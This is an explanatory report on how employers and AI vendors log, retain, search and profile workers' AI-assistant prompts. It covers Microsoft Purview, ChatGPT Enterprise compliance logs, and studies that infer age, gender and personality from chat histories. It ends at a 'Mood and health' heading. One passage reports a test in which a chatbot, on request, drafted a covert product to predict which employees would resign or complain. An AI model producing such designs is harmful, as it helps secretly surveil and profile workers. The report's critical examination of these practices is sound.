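# AI assistants at work: how employers and vendors can profile workers from their prompts

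## What an AI assistant records about a worker, and who can read it

AI assistants, such as ChatGPT, Copilot, Claude and Gemini, are programs that answer questions and carry out tasks requested in ordinary language. Whatever a person types, says or uploads is a *prompt*. People at work use assistants to draft letters, fix spreadsheets, think through problems or vent, and most of it is stored. The company that supplies the assistant (the vendor), and often the employer, keeps a *log*, a record of prompts, answers, files, times and the user's identity. Employers have long monitored how staff use email and the web, but they and the vendors can now also use logs of conversations to judge a worker's ability, plans and private circumstances.

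In August 2026, 53% of US employees used AI in their job at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week, and 16% daily, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which is based on a random sample of working adults. Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (2026) reports that the most common uses in the previous quarter were writing and editing, searching for information, and general problem-solving.

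Digital monitoring by employers is harder to count. The UK government's *Make Work Pay* (2026), a consultation paper on monitoring technology, cites a 2025 Chartered Management Institute survey of managers in which one in three organisations tracked what staff did online. Waller's *Monitoring your teams* (2025) lists emails, web browsing and screen activity among the things that employers watched. The government compares the survey result with a figure of one in five from 2023, but that figure came from a different body, so the apparent rise is less certain. Other estimates range from 20% to 85%. None of these figures measures how many employers read AI prompts.

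### Three requests from one clerk

Suppose a payroll clerk is using an assistant in a browser tab. She asks why a lookup formula in the overtime sheet returns errors for some staff, and pastes in a few rows. An hour later, after an argument, she asks how to raise a formal complaint about her manager and whether to wait until after her appraisal. Before lunch she asks whether to see a doctor about numbness in her hand that comes and goes.

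The clerk is invented, but people do type such things into company systems. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses the full query logs of a large Chinese medical-device company, where about 5,000 office and sales staff had an in-house assistant. One of the example queries it prints is about spreadsheet columns that don't line up after a deletion. In another, the writer misses lost friendships and wants to start over.

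The spreadsheet question is evidence about the clerk's *competence*. It shows that she maintains the sheet herself and which function she has not mastered, and if she asks again next month, it suggests that she did not remember the answer. Her question about the complaint concerns her *intentions*. She has not acted yet, and without the log her employer would learn of the plan only when the complaint arrived, if at all. The numb hand is a *private matter* with no obvious place in a payroll department's records. Real prompts usually fall into more than one of these categories. The pasted rows contain colleagues' pay, and a clerk who explains her grievance properly may well mention her own sick leave.

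Older forms of monitoring record much less about a worker than prompts do. Lannie Duong, a pharmacist at a medical clinic, told the Associated Press that her employer timed her calls and appointments, then asked in evaluations why she took so long with each patient (ABC News, *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways*, 2026). She often needed interpreters for patients with limited English, which the timings did not show. Keystroke counts and warehouse scanners also record a worker's pace but not the reason for it, so the manager has to guess or ask. A worker writing a prompt gives the reason without being asked, by stating what she does not know and what she plans to do next.

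That makes prompts richer than counts without making them reliable. The clerk may have asked about the numb hand on her mother's behalf.

### Where the copies arise

The first copy can be made on the clerk's own computer, if her employer manages it. Microsoft's security and compliance tools, called Purview, can capture prompts that staff type into outside assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. They do this through a browser extension on registered machines or a link built into Microsoft's Edge browser. They can also warn or stop a worker who pastes in sensitive data such as credit card numbers. Purview captures the content of these prompts only if the employer pays for the feature and chooses a setting that collects it.

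Prompts can also be recorded on the company network, where office traffic often passes through a gateway that inspects what staff send to the web. Cloudflare's *Beyond the ban* (2025), which announces one such product, describes how it works. The gateway matches a request to a known application, then to an action such as sending a prompt. It extracts the prompt, the answer and an identifier for the conversation, and language models sort the prompt by topic. The log stores the prompt and answer, encrypted with a key that the customer supplies, and a security team can use the identifier to rebuild the whole conversation.

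Cloudflare's ready-made topics cover leaks and attacks: personal data, passwords, source code, customer and financial information, and requests for malicious code. The pay rows the clerk pasted would probably match one of them. No topic covers her complaint or her numb hand, but a gateway that logs every prompt still stores what she wrote about them.

The prompt then goes to the vendor's servers, where the model runs, and stays there as chat history. The University of Nebraska tells its staff that a conversation they delete is permanently removed only after 30 days.

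When the employer provides the account, another copy of the conversation can go to the employer's *compliance store*, an archive for audits, investigations and lawsuits. OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation* describes such a feed for its plans for large organisations, including chats that users have locked with a PIN. OpenAI keeps these logs for 30 days, but the employer can download them and keep them longer. Microsoft stores copies of prompts to outside assistants, such as ChatGPT, in the worker's own mailbox, where the company's legal-search tool can find them. If several retention rules cover that mailbox, the longest one applies. Deleting the conversation in ChatGPT does not delete the copy in the mailbox.

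### Counts, text and inferences

What an employer learns depends on which layer of the record it looks at. *Usage data* are counts and times of log-ins, messages or tokens. Tokens are the units of text, about four characters of English each, that vendors use to meter use. The usage data for the clerk's morning would show three messages and the time of each. The *text* is what she wrote. An *inference* is a conclusion drawn from the usage data or the text that is not explicit in either.

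Some products separate usage data from chat content. OpenAI's *Managing data, sharing, and privacy in ChatGPT Business* tells smaller firms that the plan's analytics cover usage and credits, and that access to the analytics does not include access to anyone's chats.

The Chinese company's records show how much the layers can differ in what they reveal. From the end of March 2025, the company required its office and sales staff to submit 200 queries a month, with a warning for the first failure and a fine of 200 yuan for repeated ones. Judged by the counts, staff appeared to comply closely. Among people who used the tool at all in a given month, 12% stopped at exactly 200 queries and 95% submitted no more than 220. The times gave some reason for suspicion, since each of the last workdays of the month had 7–8% of the month's queries, against about 3% for a day in the first half. But only the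 text showed that 31% of queries were repeats or unrelated to work.

Gong and colleagues then gave a language model each query, together with the employee's position, branch and department. The model labelled whether the query related to work, assigned it to one of three relevance categories, rated its relevance from 1 to 10, classified the writer as asking, doing or expressing something, and rated the prompt's clarity from 0 to 1. On a test set of 1,000 queries, the model's categories agreed closely with those of human readers (a Cohen's kappa of 0.815, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Under the scoring guide, a generic spreadsheet question gets a 5 for relevance, a medical question outside the employee's duties gets a 3, and a serious personal question gets a 2.

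Here the researchers, rather than the company, analyzed the prompts, and they linked the results to personnel and sales records to study incentives. The company enforced its usage quota by counting. Headquarters halved the target that July because staff complained about the burden, without having looked at what they typed. However, an employer with the same logs could technically run the same classifier and use the clarity score in an appraisal.

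Inferences about intentions are the most sensitive. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) reports a test in which a chatbot, on request, drafted a specification for a covert product to profile employees. The product would use thinning calendars and less contact with other teams to estimate who was likely to resign, and signs of isolation in employees' communications to estimate who was likely to file a formal complaint. The design was a draft, and the test shows only how readily a chatbot will write one. It is still a useful comparison, because the product would need elaborate statistics to estimate something that the payroll clerk typed in a sentence.

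*Profiling* is the automatic use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as performance, health or behaviour. Automatically scoring how clearly each named employee writes prompts would be profiling, but a security officer reading one chat would not be, however intrusive the reading.

*Electronic performance monitoring* is the use of technology to observe, record and analyse how people work. Examples include call timers, keystroke counters and counts of each employee's AI messages. Monitoring can be limited to recording data, with a human manager drawing the conclusions.

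*Algorithmic management* is the use of software to assign, direct, evaluate or discipline workers. The clerk's employer would be practising it if it fed her clarity score into a program that ranked staff for promotion. The OECD, an association of mostly wealthy countries, lists 15 such uses, from drawing up schedules to keeping a performance leaderboard. Its definition includes merely collecting data about workers, which helps explain why its survey of over 6,000 managers found monitoring tools in about 90% of US firms, 67% of firms across four European countries and 32% of Japanese firms. The item closest to reading prompts is monitoring conversations, which 55% of the US firms did, according to TUAC (2025), the trade unions' advisory body at the OECD.

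### Who can read the record

Security and compliance staff are usually the first to read these records, because the tools exist for them. They look for leaks and for insider threats, meaning people with legitimate access who harm the organisation, on purpose or by mistake. *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* (Gelman, Hastings and colleagues, 2026) reviews 120 sources and treats detecting such people as a primary security purpose of workplace surveillance. The traits it lists for deliberate offenders include resentment towards the organisation and financial hardship. An analyst using that list could mistake the clerk's question about a complaint for a warning sign, when she only wants to use the company's own procedure.

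Vendors place some limits on who can read prompts. Microsoft replaces user names with codes in its tools for insider risk and for policing communications, and shows the text of captured prompts only to members of a particular role group. But someone with the right permission can reverse the codes, and the employer decides who joins the group. Company policy therefore largely determines whether a line manager or the personnel department can see a conversation. Internal investigations are one ordinary way for them to gain access, and Microsoft lists such investigations among the uses of its audit records.

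The vendor can also read the conversations, on terms that depend on the type of account. For a *workplace account*, which the employer pays for and administers, Anthropic describes the employer as the "controller", which decides how the data may be used. It describes itself as the "processor", which acts on the employer's instructions and does not train models on the conversations unless the employer opts in. Anthropic lets the account owner designated by the employer request exports that may contain conversations, files and usage patterns. OpenAI's *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account* warns users that administrators may access, retain or control what is in the account.

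A *personal account* rests on a contract between the worker and the vendor, and the employer has no administrator access to it. But an employer can still capture prompts on the device or the network, whichever account the worker uses. Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told the Associated Press that anyone on a work-issued machine should expect some monitoring. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes a clause in OpenAI's privacy policy that lets the company tell an employer that someone has opened an account with a work email address. Anthropic's consumer terms, also quoted by ConductAtlas, let Anthropic link such an account to the employer's own, and the employer's administrator may then be able to see its contents. Anthropic promises notice before linking, unless the employer has already given notice or has the duty to give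 it.

Workers mix personal and work use of AI. Lagonsin (2026), in *Employees use personal AI accounts for work, study finds*, reported that Harmonic Security, a security vendor with an interest in the findings, analyzed 1.9 million minutes of AI sessions. Employees used personal accounts for work 64.5% of the time, and 45.6% of personal AI activity took place on plans that employers paid for. If the second figure is roughly right, many company archives contain personal questions like the one about the numb hand.

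Workers are least likely to expect courts and opposing parties to read their prompts. In a lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery in the US. The University of Nebraska tells its employees that their conversations with AI are open to discovery just as email is, even those in a personal account if they used it for university work. It advises them not to discuss legal matters or internal investigations with an assistant. If the clerk's complaint ended in court, her employer's lawyers could obtain her question about waiting until after the appraisal, and her own lawyers could ask for the manager's prompts.

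## What employers can read: Microsoft 365 Copilot and ChatGPT Enterprise

The payroll clerk's employer can get her prompts without a lawsuit. How easily its staff can read them depends partly on which assistant the company bought. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams, stores its records in Purview, where the employer grants permission to read them by role. ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's plan for large organisations, supplies log files that the employer can load into software of its choice.

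### Copilot's audit record

Purview writes an audit record each time someone uses Copilot, and does so by default for business customers, according to CIAOPS's *Copilot audit logs in Purview* (2026), a how-to guide for administrators. To search the records, staff need one of two audit roles, which are sets of permissions that an administrator assigns.

According to Microsoft, the record contains the user's identity, the time, the application, the document or chat the user was working in, and the files and emails Copilot consulted for its answer. It also flags attempts to trick Copilot into breaking its rules. The prompt and the answer appear only as ID numbers. Microsoft keeps these records for 180 days by default.

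This usage data includes more than a count of messages. For the clerk's spreadsheet question, the record would show that she was using Excel at a particular minute with the overtime workbook open. If she had asked Copilot to work from a draft of her complaint, the record would include the file's name, which is often descriptive.

### The copy in the mailbox

The text goes to the worker's own mailbox, as it does for prompts to outside assistants. Microsoft puts it in a hidden folder that neither the worker nor an administrator is meant to open directly, but compliance staff can search it.

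The employer's retention policy determines how long the copy lasts. Suppose the company keeps prompts for 30 days and then deletes them. If the clerk deletes her question about the complaint on day 10, it disappears from Copilot, but the copy moves to a second hidden folder and remains searchable until day 30. A clean-up job erases it one to seven days later.

Prompts can stay searchable for up to 16 days even if the company's policy is to delete them after one. The clean-up job may take a week to move an expired prompt to the second folder, where it must stay for at least a day, and the next run may be another week away. A legal hold on the mailbox suspends the final deletion. If the clerk resigns and the company deletes her account, any prompts under a retention policy go into an inactive mailbox that the company can still search. Microsoft warns administrators that the messages visible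 in an AI app do not accurately reflect what the company still holds.

Someone with access to eDiscovery, Purview's legal-search tool, can read the copies by opening a case, selecting a mailbox, filtering for "Copilot activity" and exporting the results, according to Microsoft's instructions. Microsoft cautions that prompts also turn up in any broad search of the mailbox unless the searcher filters them out, because they are stored with emails and Teams chats. A lawyer collecting emails about overtime pay could therefore end up with the clerk's question about her numb hand.

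Searching has also become easier. Microsoft now offers an AI agent that searches files, emails, Teams messages and Copilot conversations in response to requests in ordinary language, and says it does not rely on keywords. The agent is part of a data-security product, and its obvious use is finding exposed secrets. But an employer could also use it to search for information about people, such as which staff have asked how to make a complaint.

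Copilot also draws conclusions about its users. Its "memory" holds facts that a user asked it to save and details that it inferred from past chats, which it uses to personalize later answers. Copilot stores these in a hidden mailbox folder too. According to Microsoft's *RM569612* (2026), an entry in its public list of planned features, the company was developing a way for administrators to preserve old versions of memory items for security, compliance and investigations. Legal holds don't cover memories, according to Collab365's *Microsoft releases guide for collecting Copilot data in eDiscovery searches*, so for now they are harder to preserve than prompts. If Microsoft ships the feature, an investigator could have a ready-made list of Copilot's inferences about the clerk as well as her prompts.

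### Policies that flag prompts

Nobody has to go looking for a prompt if a policy brings it to a reviewer. Purview has two tools for this.

Communication Compliance checks messages for harassment, threats, adult content and confidential information, and Microsoft has extended it to AI prompts and answers. An administrator picks a template for Copilot, selects the staff it covers and appoints reviewers. The software compares each prompt and answer with the policy, using keywords, patterns such as card numbers, and classifiers, some built on language models. A match appears in the reviewer's queue with the full text of the message. The reviewer can mark it as compliant or non-compliant, notify the worker, escalate it, export it or open a legal case, according to Microsoft's *Detect and manage risky interactions in AI apps*.

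Microsoft also gives instructions for using the same tool to send 100% of interactions with all assistants for review, with no conditions. The instructions are meant for customers who are new to AI and want "a feel for how people" use it. Microsoft warns that the volume could use up the customer's storage.

The second tool, Insider Risk Management, combines signals from across a company's systems to find people who may be leaking or stealing data. Its "Risky AI usage" policy looks for prompt injection (instructions written to hijack an assistant) and access to protected material. Microsoft's *RM394281*, another planned-feature entry, adds detection of prompts that contain sensitive information or "risky intent". These detections count towards the worker's insider risk level. Microsoft's *MC947048*, a notice to administrators, recommends using the AI signals in a "user risk score".

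That is profiling in the strict sense, because the software automatically rates how dangerous a worker may be from what she typed. It also goes further than the covert product that a chatbot drafted on request, because it is on sale. Neither standard policy targets complaints or health questions, and nor do Cloudflare's ready-made topics. But an employer can write its own keyword list, which could include "grievance" as well as slurs.

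### Who sees the text, and who sees the name

Microsoft splits access among several roles. Administrators who can see the list of AI interactions in Purview's activity explorer cannot read the prompts without a separate content-viewer role, according to Microsoft's table of permissions. A reviewer in Communication Compliance needs one of three roles and must also be on the policy's reviewer list. Global administrators, who control a company's whole Microsoft system, have no default access to Communication Compliance or Insider Risk Management, according to Microsoft's 2024 privacy guide. Microsoft bars policy writers from opening cases and investigators from writing policies, although a company can also put everyone in a single group. An employer can also restrict reviewers by region. In Microsoft's example, German investigators see only German users.

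Both tools also replace names with reversible codes by default, so a worker named Grace Taylor appears as "AnonIS8-988". The protection this gives her varies by tool. In Communication Compliance, Microsoft says, the codes hide names from users in the Analysts role, but Investigators always see them. The employer can also switch the codes off, which reveals names on past matches as well as new ones.

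Insider Risk Management also shows investigators codes instead of names until an authorised analyst reverses them. Microsoft lists several exceptions. Alerts show real names when the employer exports them to the legal-search tool or through the programming interface, but spreadsheet exports keep the codes. An AI agent that sorts alerts by priority shows names on its dashboard, and names inside files are not replaced.

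Until 2026, analysts using this tool could not read the AI conversations behind an alert while the codes were on. Microsoft's *MC1304292* (2026) announced a change in May that now lets them do so, and the feature is on by default. Microsoft presents this as more context for investigators with the same privacy protection. The name field is still coded, but a prompt often identifies its author. If the clerk had typed her manager's name, her department and the date of her appraisal, a code in place of her own name would hide very little from a colleague.

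The codes also don't hide users' identities outside these two tools. The audit record identifies the user, and a legal search starts from a particular person's mailbox.

### ChatGPT Enterprise

OpenAI has let large customers export conversations since July 2024. In December 2025 it moved that service to a new system, the Compliance Logs Platform, described in a later update to *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2024). The platform produces files that nobody can alter, each covering a window of time, with one event per line. At launch, OpenAI also added logs of administrators' actions, sign-ins and the use of Codex, its coding agent.

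Elastic, whose software searches and charts logs, publishes sample ChatGPT records. One contains a worker's email address and the full text of her message, a request to draft a release note. It also includes the conversation's title, the time, the type of device, and whether the chat was temporary, meaning that ChatGPT does not save it to the user's history. Employers may therefore still be able to read temporary chats. A sample sign-in record contains the worker's IP address and city. Other files cover requests to connected applications and the text that starts a custom agent.

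OpenAI says events arrive within minutes. Cyberhaven's *ChatGPT Enterprise Documentation*, written for customers of a tool that detects data leaks, says 99% arrive within 30 minutes. It also says that OpenAI makes conversations available to the employer for up to 30 days after the user deletes them, and keeps files uploaded to chats for only 48 hours. A tool that collects regularly will have copied nearly everything before those limits run out.

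According to OpenAI, only the workspace owner, the most senior administrator of the company's account, can approve a key that gives access to the messages themselves, while ordinary administrators can approve keys for some other logs, such as sign-ins. After that, access depends on the software that receives the downloaded files. OpenAI (2025) supplies scripts for downloading them into security-monitoring systems or a company's general data store. Purview can also take in ChatGPT Enterprise conversations. Cyberhaven's tool covers every user by default, but an employer can limit it to chosen people.

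In this arrangement the worker's name is sent with the text, and the receiving software has to do any masking. The message log can also come to be used for more than security. Elastic recommends it for security investigations, but also for finding out "which users and workspaces are most active", which a personnel department might also want to know.

### Claude and Gemini

According to Microsoft, employers can connect both ChatGPT Enterprise and Anthropic's Claude Enterprise to Purview, while Purview detects Google Gemini through browser activity. The Gemini row below therefore describes what employers get from Microsoft's tools, not from Google's own administration tools.

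| Assistant | Text visible to the employer | Named usage data | Retention | Who has access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Yes, in a hidden mailbox folder | Yes, in the audit record | Audit record: 180 days by default. Text: set by the employer's policy | Staff with audit, legal-search, compliance or content-viewer roles |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Yes, in message logs | Yes, including sign-ins and connected apps | 30 days at OpenAI; the employer's copy for as long as it chooses | Holders of a key that the owner approves, and users of the software it feeds |
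| Claude Enterprise | Yes, in exports the account owner requests, or through Purview | Yes, per user, through Purview | Exports for as long as the employer keeps them | The account owner, and staff with Purview roles |
| Google Gemini in a browser | Yes, if the employer turns on content capture | Yes, if the employer pays for the audit records | Audit record: 180 days. Text: set by the employer's policy | Staff with Purview roles |

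Every answer in the text column is "yes". The products differ more in how many people a manager has to go through to get the text, and in whether those people see the user's name first.

### Personal accounts on work machines

The tools that capture prompts on work computers and networks also cover personal accounts, though what they record varies. In its Edge browser, Microsoft records the prompts staff type into unmanaged assistants, but not the answers. A reviewer would see the clerk ask whether to wait until after her appraisal, but not what ChatGPT advised. On the network, Microsoft works with gateway products, similar to Cloudflare's, that look for sensitive information. When content capture is on, prompts to consumer ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek are subject to the same retention policies as Copilot prompts.

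Smaller vendors sell similar monitoring tools. *'What companies are facing today is an AI zoo'* (Udinmwen, October 2026) describes NordLayer's AI Scout, which shows a company its staff's AI tools, prompts and agents in one place. These vendors stress the danger of chatbots that the company never approved. None of these tools can monitor a worker who uses her own phone and mobile connection, unless the employer also manages the phone.

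### Whether the employer's reasons require named access

Employers give three main reasons for keeping these records, and all are serious. The clerk, for example, pasted her colleagues' pay into an assistant.

To stop a leak, an employer has to act before the data leave. Purview's warnings and blocks on pasting do this without anyone reading a prompt. Someone may need the worker's name afterwards to ask what happened, but only for that incident. Security staff can reasonably reply that patterns catch card numbers but miss a paraphrased trade secret, so a person must sometimes read the surrounding conversation to judge intent. That is a reason to read the text around an alert, but not to start with the worker's name, and Microsoft's own risk tool lets analysts begin with a code instead of a name.

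Finance and health care firms have legal duties to keep records, and OpenAI had those industries in mind when it launched its export service. *Control 3.1*, an unofficial guide to Copilot for financial firms, argues that the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which makes managers assess their controls over financial reporting, extends to analysis done with AI. It concludes that such firms need systematic audit logs. The logs have to include names, since an auditor will want to know who did the work. But the audit record contains no prompt text, and where a rule does require the text, a retention policy can preserve it without anyone reading it. European privacy law, by contrast, limits what employers can collect. A customer on Microsoft's community site asked how capturing individual prompts could fit the EU's data protection rules on consent and on collecting no more than necessary. The reply explained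 where the copies were and how to delete them.

Investigations are the strongest reason to let employers see both workers' names and the text of their prompts. If a worker reports that a colleague used an assistant to write threats, the employer has to read that colleague's prompts. Because it cannot know in advance whose prompts it will need, it also has a fair reason to store everyone's for a limited time. The search can still be narrow, because the legal-search tool works by mailbox and can exclude Copilot data when the case has nothing to do with AI.

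Together, these three reasons justify storing prompts under employees' names, scanning them automatically and reading a small number, but not having a person read them all. Microsoft's suggested policy of sending every AI interaction for review serves none of these reasons, since its stated aim is to learn how staff use the tools. Employers could learn much of that from counts pooled over groups large enough to hide individuals, or from a sample, since the same tool lets them lower the review percentage.

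Harassment is a harder case. Microsoft advises companies to include all staff in policies against it and to check 100% of communications to avoid missing anything. The software checks every message and reviewers see only the matches, so how much privacy workers lose depends on how often the classifier flags messages by mistake.

### Discipline for what a worker typed

Illingworth (2026) wrote in a newsletter article, *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness*, that as of 30 September 2026 no one had shown that an employer had read what a worker typed into a workplace assistant and disciplined the worker for the contents.

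Some cases come close to an employer using the content of a worker's AI prompts against them. BT, the British telecoms company, dismissed two workers after reading their Teams messages, and both won claims for unfair dismissal. In another British case, a woman without a lawyer, whose first language is Greek, used ChatGPT to write her witness statement for a sexual harassment claim. The respondents, who included the man who had run the business she worked for, objected to her writing her evidence this way, but they had not taken anything from a workplace log. A Chinese medical-device company fined workers for submitting too few queries, whatever the queries contained.

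The absence of a known case is weak evidence that no employer has disciplined a worker over a prompt. Discipline is usually private and becomes public mainly when a worker sues or talks to a journalist. An employer that learns something from a prompt can also find a second source for it and cite that instead. Some of this access is also new. OpenAI's near-immediate log feed dates from December 2025, and Microsoft opened prompts to its pseudonymised risk investigations only in mid-2026. The BT workers needed about a year to win their claims, so if an employer dismissed someone over a prompt in the summer of 2026, a tribunal might not rule on it until well into 2027.

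## What can be inferred from chats: studies of donated ChatGPT histories

A language model that reads a worker's whole chat history can estimate things she never stated, such as her age or how outgoing she is. To test how accurate these estimates are, researchers have asked ChatGPT users to donate their exported histories and fill in a questionnaire, then compared a program's guesses with the answers. The donors wrote about their private lives as well as their jobs, and none of the histories came from an employer's archive.

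### How much people disclose

For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) paid volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan for their complete ChatGPT histories, which contained about 1.24 million messages. Meta's language model Llama 3.3 flagged 34.5% of the messages as containing personal information. The typical donor had disclosed personal information within the first 14% of their messages.

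Few of the flagged messages resembled answers on a form. Only 1.5% were mainly about the user's age and 0.3% about gender. A quarter were about jobs or education, 19% habits, 12% mood or state of mind, 6% money and 4% physical health.

The researchers told the model to assume that users are asking about themselves unless they clearly say otherwise, and these shares depend on that assumption. Under that rule, the payroll clerk's question about a numb hand counts as information about her own health, even if she asked it for her mother without saying so. An employer's software would face the same problem, because the text of the question doesn't show whom it is about.

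### What redaction leaves behind

To test whether deleting self-descriptions protects users, Zaman and Garimella had the model remove every message in which a user stated an age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, for example by writing "as a single mother". They dropped donors with ten messages or fewer, which left 1,057 people. Then they gave the remaining messages to the same model and asked it for each person's country, gender and age bracket.

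The researchers scored the guesses with F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. *Precision* is how often the model is right when it gives a particular answer. When it guessed that someone was a woman, it was right 76% of the time. *Recall* is the share of a group that the model correctly identifies, which was 50% for women. F1 is an average of the two that falls closer to the lower one. For women it was 0.61, out of a possible 1. The overall score for gender averages the scores for women and men, weighted by the size of each group.

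An F1 score means little without a *baseline*, the score a simpler method would get on the same people. About two-thirds of the donors were men, so a program that always answered "man" would be correct for about two-thirds of them but would identify no women. Zaman and Garimella compared the language model with that kind of program and with a conventional statistical classifier.

| What the program guessed | Always the commonest answer | Conventional classifier | Language model |
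|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket, out of four | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The language model did far better than either baseline on country and clearly better on gender. On age it barely beat the conventional classifier.

The country score may be partly due to how the researchers cleaned the text. According to the paper's introduction, they also removed the names of places and organisations. But according to its methods section, they did this only to measure disclosure, and the model received every message that passed the self-description filter. If the names stayed in, a Nigerian user who asked about traffic in Lagos had effectively stated her country. Most Brazilians also wrote in a language that revealed theirs.

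That doubt matters less for a workplace log, because Microsoft's tools replace user names with codes but leave the rest of a prompt unchanged. In a small department, gender and age bracket might be enough to identify the writer even if she gave no other details.

The model also needs little text to make these inferences. In half of the cases where it settled on the right gender or country, it had done so after reading 5% of the person's messages. This figure leaves out the people the model never got right. It also makes the model look better at identifying men than it is, since a program that always answered "man" would be right about every man from the first message.

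For 212 of the Indian donors, the researchers also had Google and YouTube histories. Chats gave the best guesses at age, education and voting preference, while searches did better on gender, religion and income. An employer that already records web browsing would learn some new things from the chats and could confirm others.

### Whom the model got wrong

The model labelled 165 of the 360 women as men. It placed about a quarter of the Nigerians and half of the Pakistanis in the wrong country, often the United States or Britain. It put none of the 59 donors aged 45 or over in the right age group. This failure has little effect on the overall age score of 0.51 because the group is so small.

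To see why, the researchers read 600 of the short explanations that the model gave with its answers and found four recurring assumptions. The model took technical subjects such as Linux or finance as signs of a man, technical skill as a sign of a Westerner, fluent English as a sign of an American, and an interest in current technology as a sign of youth. It guessed that a user over 45 who asked about 3D modelling software was younger. A model's stated reasons do not always reflect how it reached its answer, but here they match the pattern of errors.

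An employer already knows its workers' ages and genders, so a wrong guess at those would do little damage in a personnel file. Conclusions that the employer can't check against its records are more dangerous. For example, if a model treats technical skill as a sign that the writer is a man, it may also rate the same question as less expert when it believes a woman wrote it. Zaman and Garimella didn't test for that, but anyone selling software that scores workers' prompts should be required to do so.

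Wrong guesses could also mislead an investigation. Suppose a security analyst asks a model what sort of person wrote a leaked message that has a code in place of the author's name. If the author is a female engineer, the model may well describe a young man, and suspicion falls on one of her colleagues. Or suppose a company requires its remote staff to work from Pakistan. If the model takes an employee's good English as a sign that he is in Texas, he could seem to be lying about being in Lahore. These errors don't average out over time, because they fall on the same people whenever the software runs.

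Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, built a tool that drew conclusions from people's own ChatGPT histories and showed them the results. Eighteen regular users judged 215 of these conclusions and rated 77% as accurate. Some of the mistakes had nothing to do with stereotypes. One participant had pasted in a description of a job they were applying for, and the tool recorded a detail from it as a fact about them. It recorded another participant's single request as a habit and gave a third participant someone else's name.

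The 77% figure is probably too high. Participants picked about half of the conclusions themselves because they stood out, and people tend to agree with loosely worded descriptions of their character. The job description would be more misleading at work than it was in the study. A recruiter, a manager filling a vacancy and a worker about to leave might all paste the same advertisement, but a file that recorded "is applying for this job" would be right only about the worker.

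Monteiro and colleagues also give the example of a woman who asks an assistant to help her write a short email to her manager requesting sick leave. She doesn't describe her position, her relationship with the manager or her illness, but a model can use general knowledge of how offices work to make a plausible guess at all three. Most participants were comfortable with most of the conclusions, though 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one. One of them used ChatGPT mainly for work and didn't think it needed to remember anything about family or emotions.

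ChatGPT sometimes stores its own conclusions about users. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA, in *ChatGPT складає психологічний профіль кожного користувача* (2026), reported on a study of ChatGPT's memory, which holds notes much as Copilot's does. Researchers in Germany, India and the Netherlands examined the archives of 80 users and found 2,050 notes about 65 of them. ChatGPT had written 96% of the notes without the user asking, and 52% contained psychological details. One user had asked for bands similar to Nirvana, and ChatGPT noted that the user liked Nirvana. OpenAI changed the memory system in January 2026, after the researchers had collected their data, so the proportions may differ now.

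### Personality

In *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) of ETH Zurich looked for the "Big Five" personality traits in 62,090 chats they collected from 668 ChatGPT users. These traits, the ones psychologists most often use to describe personality, are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability. The users lived in the United States and Britain and also took a standard personality test, according to Desmarais's news report on the study, *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*.

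The researchers trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, to classify each person as low, medium or high on traits such as extraversion. It beat the baseline for only some traits and some kinds of chat. The best-known result is for extraversion in chats about relationships and personal reflection, where the model was 44% more accurate than the baseline.

The 44% improvement is a relative gain. If the baseline were a random pick among three equally common levels, it would be right a third of the time, and a 44% improvement would raise that to 48%, so the classifier would still be wrong slightly more than half the time. Desmarais put the highest accuracy for any trait at 61%. The classifier did best on agreeableness and emotional stability and worst on conscientiousness (how organised and dependable someone is), which is probably the trait employers would most like to measure.

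The classifier also did better with longer histories, and someone who uses a workplace account every day for years produces a very long one. The extraversion result came from personal conversations rather than spreadsheet queries, so a worker who keeps private chats off her employer's account withholds much of the material that was most useful for judging that trait.

Other researchers found much weaker results. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, used interviews in which 555 American adults talked about recent emotional and social experiences and, in the same session, filled in a short personality questionnaire. The researchers gave the transcripts to three language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini, without training them for the task, and compared the models' scores with the questionnaire results.

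The researchers measured the match by *correlation*, which is 0 when two sets of scores are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall exactly together. The highest correlation for any single question was 0.27, for "tends to be lazy". Squaring 0.27 gives the share of the differences between people that the score accounts for, about 7%. The models also rated far too many people as highly agreeable and conscientious.

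Yet when the researchers ran a model several times on the same transcripts, it gave nearly the same scores each time. An employer that tested such a product by running it twice would be reassured by the consistent scores without learning whether they were right.

The two studies are hard to compare because one used chats and a classifier trained on the answers, and the other used interviews and untrained models. Conscientiousness was the hardest trait for the ETH classifier to predict, but it was the trait that Zhu and colleagues' models predicted best, with a correlation of 0.25.

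Training seems to help. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) reports that InterviewBERT, a program built on more than 3 million job interview transcripts, reached an average correlation of 0.37 with a related set of traits. That is better than 0.27, but it accounts for only about 14% of the differences between people.

The chatbot's instructions may matter more. *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024) reports an experiment that varied them. When the researchers told the chatbot to find out about the user's personality, the average correlation was 0.44. In the setting closest to everyday use, it was 0.13. An employer that builds its own assistant writes the assistant's instructions, so it could have the assistant steer conversations towards questions about character, and workers would have no easy way to notice. The experiment shows that this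 is possible, but it is not evidence that any employer has tried it.

### Mood and health

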